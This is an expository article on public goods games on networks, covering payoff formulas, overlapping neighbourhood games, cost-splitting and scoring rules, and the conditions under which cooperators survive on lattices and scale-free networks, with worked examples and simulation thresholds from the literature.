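# Public goods games on networks: overlapping neighbourhood games and the unequal exposure of well-connected players

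## The public goods game in one group and in a mixed population

The public goods game models collective effort. Each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pot, which is then multiplied by some factor and split equally among everyone in the group, including those who contributed nothing. Economists use the game in laboratory experiments on free-riding. Evolutionary game theorists, who study how behaviour spreads when successful individuals leave more offspring or attract more imitators, use it to ask how cooperation could survive.

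*Public goods games* (Hauert, 2005) describes a typical laboratory version of the game. Six players have $10 each, and the experimenter triples whatever they put into the pot and divides it equally among them. If all six contribute everything, each ends with $30. But each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player who gave it, so a player who cares only about money keeps the $10, and a group of such players ends with $10 each. Hauert's everyday parallels include alarm calls and group defence among animals, and health insurance and public transport among people.

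### One group

Theoretical work mostly reduces the choice to two options. In a group of G players, a cooperator pays a cost c into the pot and a defector pays nothing. The synergy factor r, a number greater than 1, multiplies the total, and all G players split the result equally. If n of them cooperate, the payoffs are:

cooperator: rcn/G − c

defector: rcn/G

Take G = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. Every unit in the pot becomes three, of which each player receives 0.6.

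| Cooperators in the group | Each player's share | A cooperator earns | A defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | – |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

In every mixed group, a defector earns exactly 1 more than each cooperator in that group. This difference equals the cost c and does not depend on r. A player who switches from cooperation to defection gains less than 1, because switching also shrinks the pot. In a fully cooperative group, a cooperator who stops contributing saves 1 but loses the 0.6 that its own contribution brought back, so its payoff rises from 2.0 to 2.4.

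In general, a player gains c(1 − r/G) by defecting, however many others cooperate. Defection is therefore always the better choice for the individual when r is below G. In the example, the defector gains 0.4, while the other four players lose 0.6 each, or 2.4 in all. If all five defect, each earns nothing, whereas each would have earned (r − 1)c = 2 if all had cooperated. *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games* notes that individual and group interests align only when r exceeds the group size.

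Suppose r = 6 in the same group of five. Each unit contributed now returns 1.2 to the player who contributed it, so contributing is profitable, yet any defector in the group still finishes 1 ahead of the cooperators. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, describe defection under such conditions as an act of spite, since the defector gives up 0.2 and reduces every other player's payoff by 1.2. This matters for evolution, where success depends on doing better than others.

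Hauert and McAvoy also point out that one game among G players is equivalent to each player taking part in G − 1 two-player games, provided the population has no structure. In the worked example, a cooperator bears a net cost of 0.4 and gives 0.6 to each of four others. This is equivalent to four separate favours, each costing 0.1 and worth 0.6 to the recipient. The equivalence can fail in a structured population because members of the same group may be unable to meet in pairs.

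### A large mixed population

Evolutionary models assume only that members of a population tend to copy whoever earns more, not that they reason. The simplest such population is well-mixed, meaning that every individual is equally likely to meet every other, so groups form at random, play, dissolve and form again. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, stress that this assumption applies to learning as well as play, so the individuals a player might imitate are a random sample, just as its partners are. Cooperators therefore have no tendency to be grouped with other cooperators.

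Let x be the fraction of cooperators in a very large population. Whatever a player does itself, it finds on average (G − 1)x cooperators among its co-players. What it receives from other people's contributions is then the same on average for both types, and only its own contribution makes a difference: that costs c and brings back rc/G. Defectors are ahead by c(1 − r/G), the same quantity as the gain from switching in a single group. If strategies spread in proportion to their advantage in payoff, x follows the replicator equation, the standard description of imitation or natural selection in a large population:

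dx/dt = −x(1 − x) c(1 − r/G)

When r is below G, the right-hand side is negative at every mixture of the two types, so cooperators decline whenever the population starts with at least one defector to copy. In the example, a population that starts half and half has fewer than 2% cooperators by time 10, and average earnings fall from 1 to less than 0.04. Imitation does not stop this decline, because each decision to copy depends on what two individuals earn at that moment, and defectors always earn more. When r is above G, the sign reverses and, as *First carrot, then stick* sets out, the same equation leads to full cooperation.

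Cooperators can spread even though defectors out-earn them in every mixed group. Suppose again that r = 6 and G = 5, with half the population cooperating. A cooperator's group contains three cooperators on average (itself and two of the four others), so it earns 3 × 1.2 − 1 = 2.6. A defector's group contains two, so it earns 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. Hauert and McAvoy call this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the total. Cooperators make up their losses in groups where everyone cooperates, and defectors do badly in groups where nobody contributes.

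The dividing line is r = G only if all groups are the same size. Pires and Broom (2026), in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, observe that "well-mixed" does not specify group size once games involve more than two players. In their model, individuals move independently among sites and play with whoever is there. When a large population averages two individuals per site, a player's group averages three, including the player, but their formula puts the threshold for cooperation at a synergy factor of about 2.3, not 3. The threshold is lower because the return on a player's own contribution is r/G, so small groups raise the average return more than large groups lower it. A player alone at a site gets back r times its contribution. Group sizes also vary on most networks, so comparing r with a single group size is a rough guide at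 best.

### Finite populations

In a finite population the dividing line moves upwards, for a simple reason: a cooperator cannot be its own co-player. Suppose i of N individuals cooperate. A cooperator draws its G − 1 partners from the remaining N − 1 individuals, of whom i − 1 cooperate. A defector draws from N − 1 individuals of whom i cooperate. The average payoffs, which Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, write out in full, are:

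cooperator: (rc/G) × [1 + (G − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1)] − c

defector: (rc/G) × (G − 1)i/(N − 1)

Subtract the defector's payoff from the cooperator's and i cancels, leaving:

(rc/G) × (N − G)/(N − 1) − c

Cooperators earn more on average when this is positive, that is, when

r > G(N − 1)/(N − G)

For groups of five, the threshold is 5.02 in a population of 1,000, 5.21 in a population of 100, 6.33 for 20 individuals, 9 for ten and 25 for six. With N = 5 the whole population plays one game and no value of r is enough. Everyone gets the same share, but only cooperators have contributed. The groups made up only of cooperators, which allowed cooperation to succeed in the large population, cannot form while any defector remains. Hauert and McAvoy emphasise the perverse result that, with r above N, each individual would earn more by cooperating and yet cooperation still loses, because a contribution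 raises everybody's income equally and leaves the contributor c behind the defectors.

The condition also holds for a wider class of games. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the synergy factor depend on how many group members contribute. They assume that new strategies appear rarely and that payoffs only slightly influence imitation. Cooperation is then the more common strategy in the long run if the synergy factor in a fully cooperative group exceeds G(N − 1)/(N − G), whatever its value in other groups. Their simulations with 100 individuals in groups of five agree with the formula, both when returns rise smoothly and when they jump once enough players contribute.

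### Networks, copying and the strength of selection

People and animals rarely meet at random. A network represents a population as points, one for each player, with links between players who interact. Linked players are neighbours, and a player's degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has. On a lattice, or regular grid, all players have the same degree, which is four on the usual square lattice and six on the triangular one. In a scale-free network, most players have few neighbours and a few have very many. Such networks arise, for example, when newcomers prefer to link to players who already have many links. A player whose degree is far above the average is called a hub.

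Unlike degree, the clustering coefficient, C, measures how often a player's neighbours are linked to each other, as a share of all pairs of those neighbours. C is zero on the square lattice. On the triangular lattice, a player's six neighbours form 15 pairs, six of which are linked, so C = 0.4.

In a complete network, everyone is everyone else's neighbour. If each player plays with all its neighbours at once, every game includes the entire population, so the result for N = G applies. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial evolutionary public goods game on complete graph and dense complex networks*, studied this case in a version of the game that also lets players stay out for a small fixed income. They found no stable state dominated by cooperators even at very high r, and one simulation with 100,000 players and r = 2,000 ended in universal defection. Cooperators could dominate on random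 networks with few links per player. Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, computed thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players and found that only complete networks can never support cooperation.

On a network, players copy only their neighbours, and models differ in how. Under pairwise comparison, a randomly chosen player looks at one random neighbour and is likelier to copy that neighbour the better the neighbour did. The usual formula for the probability is

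1/(1 + exp[−δ × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)])

where δ is the strength of selection. Under death-birth updating, a randomly chosen player dies or gives up its strategy, and its neighbours compete to fill the place, the better-paid ones with better odds. The difference is easy to overlook. A player's own earnings protect it from change under pairwise comparison, but they count for nothing under death-birth updating when its own turn comes to be replaced.

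Selection is weak when δ is close to zero, so that a player copies a neighbour with probability near one half whatever their payoffs, and strong when δ is large and players almost always copy the better earner. A neighbour who earns 0.4 more is copied with probability 0.501 at δ = 0.01 and 0.98 at δ = 10. Theorists favour the weak limit because it permits exact results, and they defend it by arguing that a single game usually has little influence on anyone's success. In a mixed population, the strength of selection does not change which type is favoured, because the payoff gap between the two types is the same at every composition. For r = 3, groups of five, 100 players and rare new strategies, defection is favoured at both δ = 0.01 and δ = 1, but the formulas of Nguyen and colleagues give full cooperation about 40% of the time at the lower value and practically never at the higher. On a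 network, payoffs depend on who is next to whom, so a result for weak selection may not hold under strong selection.

Exact work on networks commonly tests whether selection favours cooperation by placing one cooperator at random among defectors and calculating the probability that its strategy takes over the population. Wang and Su use this test, as do Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*. If payoffs had no influence, the probability of takeover would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation when the probability exceeds 1/N, and the value of r above which this happens is the network's critical synergy factor, r*.

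Even the simplest networks depart from the mixed-population benchmark. On a square lattice, where each player and its four neighbours form a group of five, cooperators survive at synergy factors well below r = G, according to *Statistical physics of human cooperation (2017)*. The lattice's groups persist from round to round and share members, but every player belongs to the same number of them. In most networks, that number varies between players. If every player hosts a game for its neighbours, someone with three neighbours plays in four games and a hub with sixty plays in sixty-one, so the hub shares in more pots and has more chances to meet defectors. How does cooperation change when a network fixes the groups, makes them overlap, and places some players in far more of them than others?

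## How overlapping neighbourhood games are built and scored

A network's links show who interacts with whom, but not who meets as a group. A model of group games on a network therefore has to assume which players form a group, as Gómez-Gardeñes, Romance and colleagues (2010) point out in *Evolutionary Games defined at the Network Mesoscale*. Most models assume that every player hosts a game for itself and all its neighbours.

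Szabó and Hauert (2002), in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, describe this arrangement for the square lattice, where a player's score is the sum of its earnings in five games, one on its own site and one on each neighbouring site. To save computing time, they simulated only the game on the player's own site, which they report changed the dynamics only slightly. Peña and Rochat (2012), in *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games*, credit Santos, Santos and Pacheco with extending the lattice game to scale-free networks in 2008.

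### From links to games

Each of the N players hosts one game. A player with k neighbours takes part in k + 1 games, its own and one hosted by each neighbour. In the standard model, which *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues, 2026) also uses, a player has one strategy for all k + 1 games, so a cooperator contributes to all of them and a defector to none. After all N games, each player totals its earnings, compares the total with a neighbour's and may change strategy. The next round uses the same groups.

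Take five players. Ana has links to Ben, Cleo and Dan. Ben and Cleo also have a link to each other, and Dan has one to Eve, who has no other neighbour. They play five games:

| Host | Players | Group size |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | 4 |
| Ben | Ana, Ben, Cleo | 3 |
| Cleo | Ana, Ben, Cleo | 3 |
| Dan | Ana, Dan, Eve | 3 |
| Eve | Dan, Eve | 2 |

A player's degree determines both the size of the game it hosts and the number of games it plays. Ana hosts a four-player game and plays in four games, while Eve hosts a two-player game and plays in two. Ben's and Cleo's games have the same three members but are separate games with separate pots, and a cooperator contributes to both.

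*Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (Battiston, Cencetti and colleagues, 2020) notes that links among a host's neighbours do not affect the host's own game. If Ben and Cleo had no link, Ana's game would still have the same four players, but Ben's and Cleo's games would each shrink to a pair with Ana.

### The payoff formula

Let xₗ be 1 if player l cooperates and 0 if it defects, let cₗ be the amount that l pays into each of its games when it cooperates, and let Gⱼ be the size of j's game. Player i then earns

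payoff of i = Σⱼ (r/Gⱼ) × (Σₗ cₗxₗ) − Gᵢcᵢxᵢ

The outer sum runs over i and its neighbours, who host all the games i plays in. The inner sum runs over j and j's neighbours and gives the money in j's pot before multiplication. The last term is the total i pays. It contains Gᵢ because the number of games a player joins equals the size of the game it hosts.

Suppose r = 3, a cooperator pays 1 into each of its games, and only Ana and Dan cooperate. Ana's pot receives 2, which becomes 6 and gives each of the four players 1.5. Ben's and Cleo's pots each receive 1 from Ana and pay 1 to each of their three players. Dan's pot receives 2 and pays each player 2, and Eve's pot receives 1 and pays each player 1.5.

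| Player | Ana's game | Ben's game | Cleo's game | Dan's game | Eve's game | Paid in | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (cooperates) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 0 | 3.5 |
| Cleo | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 0 | 3.5 |
| Dan (cooperates) | 1.5 | – | – | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Eve | – | – | – | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

The two cooperators pay in 7 and the pots pay out 21, so the five players gain 14 between them. Ana collects the most from the pots, 5.5, but ends with the lowest net payoff because she pays into all four of her games.

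### Whom a contribution reaches

Ana's four payments turn into 12. Ana gets back 3.75, Ben and Cleo receive 2.75 each, Dan receives 1.75 and Eve receives 1. Eve is not Ana's neighbour, but both play in Dan's game. In general, two players share a game if they are neighbours or have a neighbour in common. A player's contributions therefore reach everyone within two links of that player and no one else.

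A short matrix calculation counts the shared games. The adjacency matrix A is a table with a row and a column for every player, with a 1 wherever two players are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I, which has 1s on the diagonal, includes each player in its own game, so A + I records who plays in whose game. Multiplying A + I by itself counts, for every pair, the games that both play in:

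| (A + I)² | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Eve | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each diagonal entry is the number of games one player takes part in. Two neighbours share the two games they host, plus one for every neighbour they have in common. Two players who aren't linked share only the games hosted by their common neighbours. Ana and Ben share three games because Cleo is a neighbour of both, while Ana and Dan share two.

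The count of shared games treats them all alike, but Peña and Rochat observe that some pairs meet mostly in small groups and others in large ones. Calculating how much one player receives from another requires weighting each shared game by 1/G, where G is the number of players in it. Ana and Ben share one four-player game and two three-player games, so their weights add up to 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12. Multiplying by r = 3 gives the 2.75 that Ben receives from Ana.

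On the square lattice, a player has four neighbours but plays with twelve other players. It shares two games with each neighbour, two with each of the four players diagonally next to it, and one with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line. Since all groups have five members, a diagonal player gains as much from a cooperator's payments as a neighbour does. In total, 20% of what those payments produce returns to the cooperator, 32% goes to its neighbours and 48% goes to players with whom it has no link.

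Players can affect each other's payoffs at a greater distance than they can copy each other. Eve profits from Ana's cooperation but cannot copy Ana directly because they are not neighbours. Under death-birth updating, the two also compete to fill Dan's place when Dan is replaced.

This reach also distinguishes neighbourhood games from two-player games played along the links of the same network. If Ana played only two-player games with her neighbours, Eve would get nothing from Ana's cooperation. A single linear game breaks down into pairwise exchanges, as Hauert and McAvoy explain, but on a network some of those exchanges are between people who aren't linked.

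The linear game among three microbes described by Perc and colleagues reduces to pairwise interactions in the same way. With a cost of 1, each cooperator gives r/3 to each of the other two and bears a net cost of 1 − r/3. Perc and colleagues, however, present the game as one that pairwise interactions cannot reproduce.

Sharing games with players beyond one's neighbours appears to affect how cooperation evolves. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that in two-player games on the square lattice, cooperators could survive at the lowest r when players made a moderate number of copying errors. In groups of five, cooperators did best with almost no errors, as they do on the triangular lattice, where many neighbours are linked to one another. The researchers attribute this to shared membership linking players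 who are not neighbours, which creates triangles that the square lattice lacks.

### When a contribution pays for itself

In one isolated group, contributing pays the contributor only if r exceeds G. On a network a player's games can have several sizes, and its single strategy applies to them all. Suppose everyone else's choice is fixed and player i considers cooperating at a cost of c per game. In j's game its payment brings back rc/Gⱼ. Over all its games, i gains

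c × (r Σⱼ 1/Gⱼ − Gᵢ)

where j again runs over i and its neighbours. What the others do cancels out, because i receives its share of their contributions either way. Cooperating is profitable for i if

r > Gᵢ / (Σⱼ 1/Gⱼ)

The right-hand side is the harmonic mean of the sizes of i's games, which is the number of games divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their sizes. On a regular network, every game has k + 1 players, so the harmonic mean is also k + 1 and the condition reduces to the familiar r > G. On an uneven network, the break-even value of r varies from player to player.

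| Player | Sizes of its games | Break-even r | Pays in | Gets back of its own money at r = 3 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3.20 | 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 |
| Ben, Cleo (each) | 4, 3, 3 | 3.27 | 3 | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| Dan | 4, 3, 2 | 2.77 | 3 | 3.25 | +0.25 |
| Eve | 3, 2 | 2.40 | 2 | 2.50 | +0.50 |

At r = 3, then, Ana, Ben and Cleo would each do better by defecting, whereas Dan and Eve would do better by cooperating because both play in Eve's game, which has only two players. Anyone who pays into that game gets back 1.5 times the payment, so it is no longer a dilemma. Dan's profit there outweighs a loss of 0.25 in Ana's game. Dan would stop paying into Ana's pot if he could decide game by game, but each player must use the same strategy in every game.

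The five net figures, counting Ben's and Cleo's separately, add up to zero because r equals the average group size, which is 3 here. If everyone in a game contributes, each member gets back rc/G from its own contribution, so the members together get back rc, whatever the group size. Over N games these returns total rcN, while the players pay c times the sum of all group sizes. The two totals are equal when r equals the average group size. Researchers often divide r by that average to put different networks on one scale, as Perc and colleagues do, but the average doesn't show who gains from contributing and who loses.

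The size of a hub's own group has little effect on the value of r at which the hub breaks even by cooperating. Suppose a hub has sixty neighbours, each of degree four. One of its games has 61 players, but the other sixty have five each, and the hub breaks even at r = 5.08. If the neighbours are linked only to the hub, those sixty games are pairs and the hub breaks even at r = 2.03. Each neighbour then plays in one pair and one group of 61, and breaks even at r = 3.87. When r is between 2.03 and 3.87, the hub therefore gains by cooperating, while a neighbour that cooperates lowers its own payoff.

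Players can therefore face different problems at the same value of r on two networks with the same average degree. Manfredi and colleagues simulate 1,000 players at whole-number values of r from 1 to 5 on a ring-shaped lattice, a small-world network (the same ring with a few links rewired at random) and a scale-free network, each with an average degree of four. At r = 4, every game on the ring has five players and is a dilemma. The scale-free network grows by adding players who arrive with two links, and in large networks of this type about half the players never acquire a third. About half the games therefore have only three players, and anyone who pays into one of these gets back a third more than they paid. If cooperation does better on the scale-free network at such values of r, hubs may be only part of the reason.

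Cooperation can survive below the break-even point on the square lattice and loses even above it on a complete network, so the break-even point does not predict whether cooperation will evolve.

### Splitting the cost and averaging the earnings

So far a cooperator has paid the same amount, c, into every game, a rule known as cost per game. A cooperator with sixty neighbours then pays 61c in total. Under the alternative, cost per player, a cooperator with k neighbours splits a single c equally among its games, paying c/(k + 1) into each. Switching between the rules changes only cₗ in the payoff formula. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues trace both rules to 2008 work by Santos, Santos and Pacheco.

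Battiston and colleagues compare cost per game to costs that add up, such as taxes, and cost per player to a limited resource, such as the time a researcher divides among several projects. In the 2008 simulations, uneven networks helped cooperation much more under cost per player than under cost per game.

Splitting the cost leaves every player's break-even point unchanged, because it divides both the player's payments and the returns on them by the number of games the player is in. The condition for a profit is still that r exceeds the harmonic mean of the group sizes. The split does reduce the amounts at stake, most of all for hubs. With r = 3 and c = 1, the earlier hub whose sixty neighbours have degree four pays 61 under cost per game, recovers about 36 and loses about 25 by cooperating. A player on the square lattice pays 5, recovers 3 and loses 2. Under cost per player, the hub loses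 0.41 and the lattice player loses 0.40.

A model must also turn a player's many earnings into one score. The accumulated payoff is their sum, and the averaged payoff is that sum divided by the number of games. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) offers a reason for each: sums reflect the fact that players have different numbers of neighbours, while averages roughly allow for the cost of keeping up relationships. The two cost rules and the two scores make four combinations. With Ana and Dan cooperating, r = 3 and c = 1, they give:

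| Player | Cost per game, accumulated | Cost per game, averaged | Cost per player, accumulated | Cost per player, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Ben, Cleo (each) | 3.50 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Dan | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Eve | 3.50 | 1.75 | 1.08 | 0.54 |

When payoffs accumulate, Dan scores higher than Ana under cost per game and the same as Ana under cost per player. Under cost per game, Ben and Eve have the same accumulated payoff, but Eve's average payoff is much higher.

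Wang and colleagues express the averaged payoff as a random walk. The walk starts at player i, moves to one of i's games at random, and then moves to a random player in that game, possibly i itself. Under cost per game, i's averaged payoff is rc times the probability that this second player cooperates, minus c if i cooperates. The probability that the walk returns to i is 1 divided by the harmonic mean of i's group sizes. The break-even rule therefore means that cooperating raises i's payoff if r times the probability of returning exceeds 1.

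Cost-splitting and averaging have opposite effects on a well-connected player because splitting divides by the giver's number of games and averaging divides by the receiver's. Ana and Eve share only Dan's game, where at r = 3 a payment of 1 yields 1 for each player. With accumulated payoffs and cost per game, Ana's cooperation adds 1 to Eve's score, and Eve's would add 1 to Ana's. If the cost is split instead, Ana adds 0.25 to Eve's score and Eve would add 0.5 to Ana's, which favours Ana, who is better connected. With cost per game and averaging, Ana adds 0.5 to Eve's score and Eve would add 0.25 to Ana's.

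*Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) describes the same imbalance for two-player games on a star, a network in which one hub is the only neighbour of N others. A cooperating hub adds b to each neighbour's score, whether payoffs are accumulated or averaged over each player's games. A cooperating neighbour adds b to the hub's score if payoffs are accumulated, but only b/N if they are averaged.

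The choice of score can decide whether a cooperator or a defector looks more successful. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo cooperate under cost per game while Dan and Eve defect, with r = 2.2. Ana's total payoff is 2.78 and Dan's is 2.38, so under pairwise comparison Dan is more likely to copy Ana than Ana is to copy Dan. If payoffs are averaged over each player's games, Ana scores 0.70 and Dan 0.79, so Ana is more likely to copy Dan.

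Accumulated scores are also sensitive to an entry fee that would make no difference to anyone's lead in a single group. If every player, cooperator or defector, must pay the same fee to enter each game, averaged payoffs all fall by that amount and nobody's lead changes. Accumulated payoffs fall by the fee times the number of games, so Ana loses twice as much as Eve. With a fee of 0.5, Ana's lead of 0.40 over Dan in the last example becomes a deficit of 0.10. On an uneven network, assuming that a game without contributors has a payoff of zero therefore affects how players compare, because it means that an additional game among defectors doesn't lower a player's accumulated score.

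On a lattice these choices matter much less, because all players have the same number of games. On the square lattice, splitting the cost or averaging divides every payoff by five. This has the same effect on copying as making selection five times weaker, and it gives no position an advantage.

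## Why cooperators survive on lattices

All players on a lattice have equal exposure because each plays the same number of games and every game has the same number of players. Any difference in payoff therefore comes from a player's own strategy and the strategies of nearby players.

However, players have to keep the same neighbours. In *Cooperation in regular lattices*, Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022) ran a control in which players kept their group size but drew new partners from the whole population at every step. Cooperators survived only when r exceeded G, as in a well-mixed population, and they never coexisted with defectors.

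When players have fixed neighbours, copying alone produces patches of cooperators and patches of defectors. A player who starts cooperating has copied a neighbour, so new cooperators always appear next to existing ones, and the same is true of defectors. Players therefore change strategy only along the borders between patches.

### A straight border

Suppose cooperators fill the left half of a square lattice and defectors the right half, with a cost of 1 per game. A cooperator on the border and the defector facing it each play five games, with these numbers of contributors:

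| Host of the game | Border cooperator's games | Border defector's games |
|---|---|---|
| The player itself | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour above | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour below | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour to the left | 5 | 4 |
| Neighbour to the right | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 7 |

Each contribution gives r/5 to every player in the game, so the cooperator earns 18r/5 − 5 and the defector earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more once r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27, although a contribution gives its contributor a net gain only when r exceeds 5.

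At r = 3, for example, the cooperator earns 5.8 and the defector 4.2. The cooperator still has an incentive to defect, since it would earn 7.8 if it alone switched. But players in these models copy neighbours, and the defector across the border earns less. The cooperator receives 13r/5 from other players' contributions and the defector only 7r/5, because the cooperator has more cooperators around it. In a mixed population, both types would receive the same amount from others on average.

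### Rough borders and lone defectors

Borders don't stay straight, because players update at random. The same counting gives the payoffs of a neighbouring cooperator and defector in other arrangements on the square lattice:

| Arrangement | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Cooperator ahead when r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 18r/5 − 5 | 7r/5 | 2.27 |
| Corner of a large block of cooperators | 13r/5 − 5 | r | 3.13 |
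| Step in a border | 3r − 5 | 2r | 5 |
| One cooperator among defectors | r − 5 | 2r/5 | 8.33 |
| One defector among cooperators | 23r/5 − 5 | 4r | 8.33 |

A step forms where the upper part of the cooperators' front lies one column ahead of the lower part. The table compares the last cooperator in the extra column with the defector directly below it. That defector also has a cooperating neighbour on the main front, who earns 4r − 5, which is more than the defector earns once r exceeds 2.5. When r is between 2.5 and 5, the step can move either way, because the cooperator may copy the defector below or the defector may copy the cooperator on the main front. This is one reason why cooperators need a higher r to survive than the straight border suggests.

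A lone cooperator does badly at any moderate r, so cooperation has to start from a group. A lone defector among cooperators does very well because all five of its games have four contributors, which gives it a payoff of 4r. Each of its neighbours shares two games with it, receives less from each of those than from each of its other three games, and contributes 5 in total.

The overlap between groups protects the lone defector. On any regular network, a cooperating neighbour out-earns it only if

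r > G²/(G − s)

where s is the number of games the two share. The more games they share, the more of the defector's damage falls on the very player it might copy. On the square lattice s = 2, which gives 8.33.

Manfredi and colleagues analyse a ring on which each player is linked to the two nearest players on either side. A lone defector shares four games with each adjacent player and three with each player two steps away. The players two steps away have the highest payoffs among its neighbours, 22r/5 − 5, so if players copy only neighbours with higher payoffs, the defector never changes strategy for r up to 12.5. At r = 4, the defector earns 16, compared with 12.6 for those neighbours and 15 for a cooperator too far away to be affected.

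A lone defector's success leads its neighbours to copy it, which reduces its income. Once one neighbour has copied it, the two defectors earn 16r/5 each, and neither will copy a cooperator unless r exceeds 6.25. In a row of three defectors, the outer two can switch to cooperation once r exceeds 4.17, and in a row of four, once it exceeds 3.13. At r = 4, patches of defectors can therefore grow to a few players and shrink again, but the last defector never switches to cooperation.

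Manfredi and colleagues simulated 1,000 players with and without a tendency to follow the majority. Without it, cooperators died out at r = 2 but made up 98.1% of the population at r = 4 and 97.6% at r = 5. A few defectors always remained at r = 4 and r = 5. At r = 3, some runs ended in universal defection and others in high cooperation, with an average of 69.5%. These results fit the payoffs at a border on the ring, where no cooperator earns more than a defector it could convert until r exceeds 25/9, or about 2.78.

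Cooperators also survive better when neighbourhoods are compact. When the researchers rewired 5% of the ring's links at random, average cooperation fell from 69.5% to 1.1% at r = 3 and from 98.1% to 91.6% at r = 4. Rewiring kept the average number of neighbours at four but gave some players neighbours in distant parts of the ring, so defectors had more ways into a patch of cooperators.

Two features of these simulations call for care. All players update at the same time, which Perc and colleagues warn can produce spurious results, especially when players make no errors. Players also never copy a neighbour who earns less, so the update rule itself guarantees that a lone defector with the highest income in its neighbourhood will keep defecting.

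If players' scores include only the game they host themselves, a lone defector is even safer. On a network with four neighbours per player, it earns 4r/5 and each neighbour earns 4r/5 − 1, so it stays ahead however large r becomes. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, study this case on random networks where every player has four neighbours. With r above 5 and no copying errors, a patch of defectors alternates between one and two members. The patch moves across the network because either member of a pair may switch to cooperating. Patches that meet merge and shrink back to one or two players. The share of defectors falls in inverse proportion to time until a finite network has only one such patch left, which survives indefinitely.

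### Thresholds in simulations

Payoff comparisons at individual borders are not enough to predict how a whole population develops, because every change of strategy alters the payoffs nearby. Researchers therefore simulate large lattices, usually starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors placed at random and using pairwise comparison with some noise. The noise, K, is the reciprocal of the strength of selection δ, so at K = 0 players copy only better earners.

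On the square lattice, with K = 0.5 and scores summed over all five games, cooperators survive only if r exceeds 3.74 and eliminate defectors only if r exceeds 5.49. These are the most widely used figures for this lattice. Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, give both as benchmarks and credit them to the 2009 work of Szolnoki and colleagues. Those simulations used lattices of 400 × 400 to 1,600 × 1,600 players. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* notes that the share of cooperators changes continuously at both thresholds.

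The lattice preserves cooperators when the multiplication factor is between 3.74 and 5, and defectors when it is between 5 and 5.49. In a large well-mixed population, cooperators would disappear in the first range and defectors in the second.

The upper threshold is well below 8.33, the value at which a lone defector stops earning more than its neighbours, and noise can account for much of the gap. At r = 5.5, a lone defector earns 1.7 more than each of its neighbours, but with K = 0.5 it still copies a neighbour in about 3% of comparisons. Larger patches of defectors meanwhile shrink, because even the steps in their borders favour cooperators once r exceeds 5.

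Szabó and Hauert found a higher threshold for survival, 4.526, when they scored players on their own game only. They set K at 0.1 and added a small cost of changing strategy, also 0.1. Just above the threshold, cooperators lived in isolated colonies that wandered, merged and split. Szabó and Hauert also tried a pair approximation, which tracks how often each combination of two neighbours occurs but ignores larger patterns. It put the threshold far too low, at 2.694, because survival depends heavily on the shape of whole patches.

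| Simulation | Network | Games in the score | Noise K | Cooperators survive above | Defectors disappear above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Hauert | Square lattice | Own | 0.1 | 4.53 | – |
| Szolnoki and Perc | Square lattice | All five | 0.5 | 3.74 | 5.49 |
| Takiguchi and Nemoto | Random, four neighbours each | Own | 0 | 2.5 | Never |

Payoffs from one game are about a fifth of those from five, so K = 0.1 in the first row disturbs copying about as much as K = 0.5 in the second. Most of the difference between 4.53 and 3.74 therefore probably comes from the scoring rule. If so, the shortcut of counting only one game is less harmless than Szabó and Hauert suggested. Flores and colleagues simulated both rules at K = 0.1 and also generally found more cooperation when all games counted.

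Flores and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of games in which a cooperator benefits from its own contributions. But the cooperator also contributes to each of those games, and it still gets back r/5 of each contribution. The straight border doesn't explain the difference either, since cooperators there score higher than defectors under own-game scoring once r exceeds 5/3.

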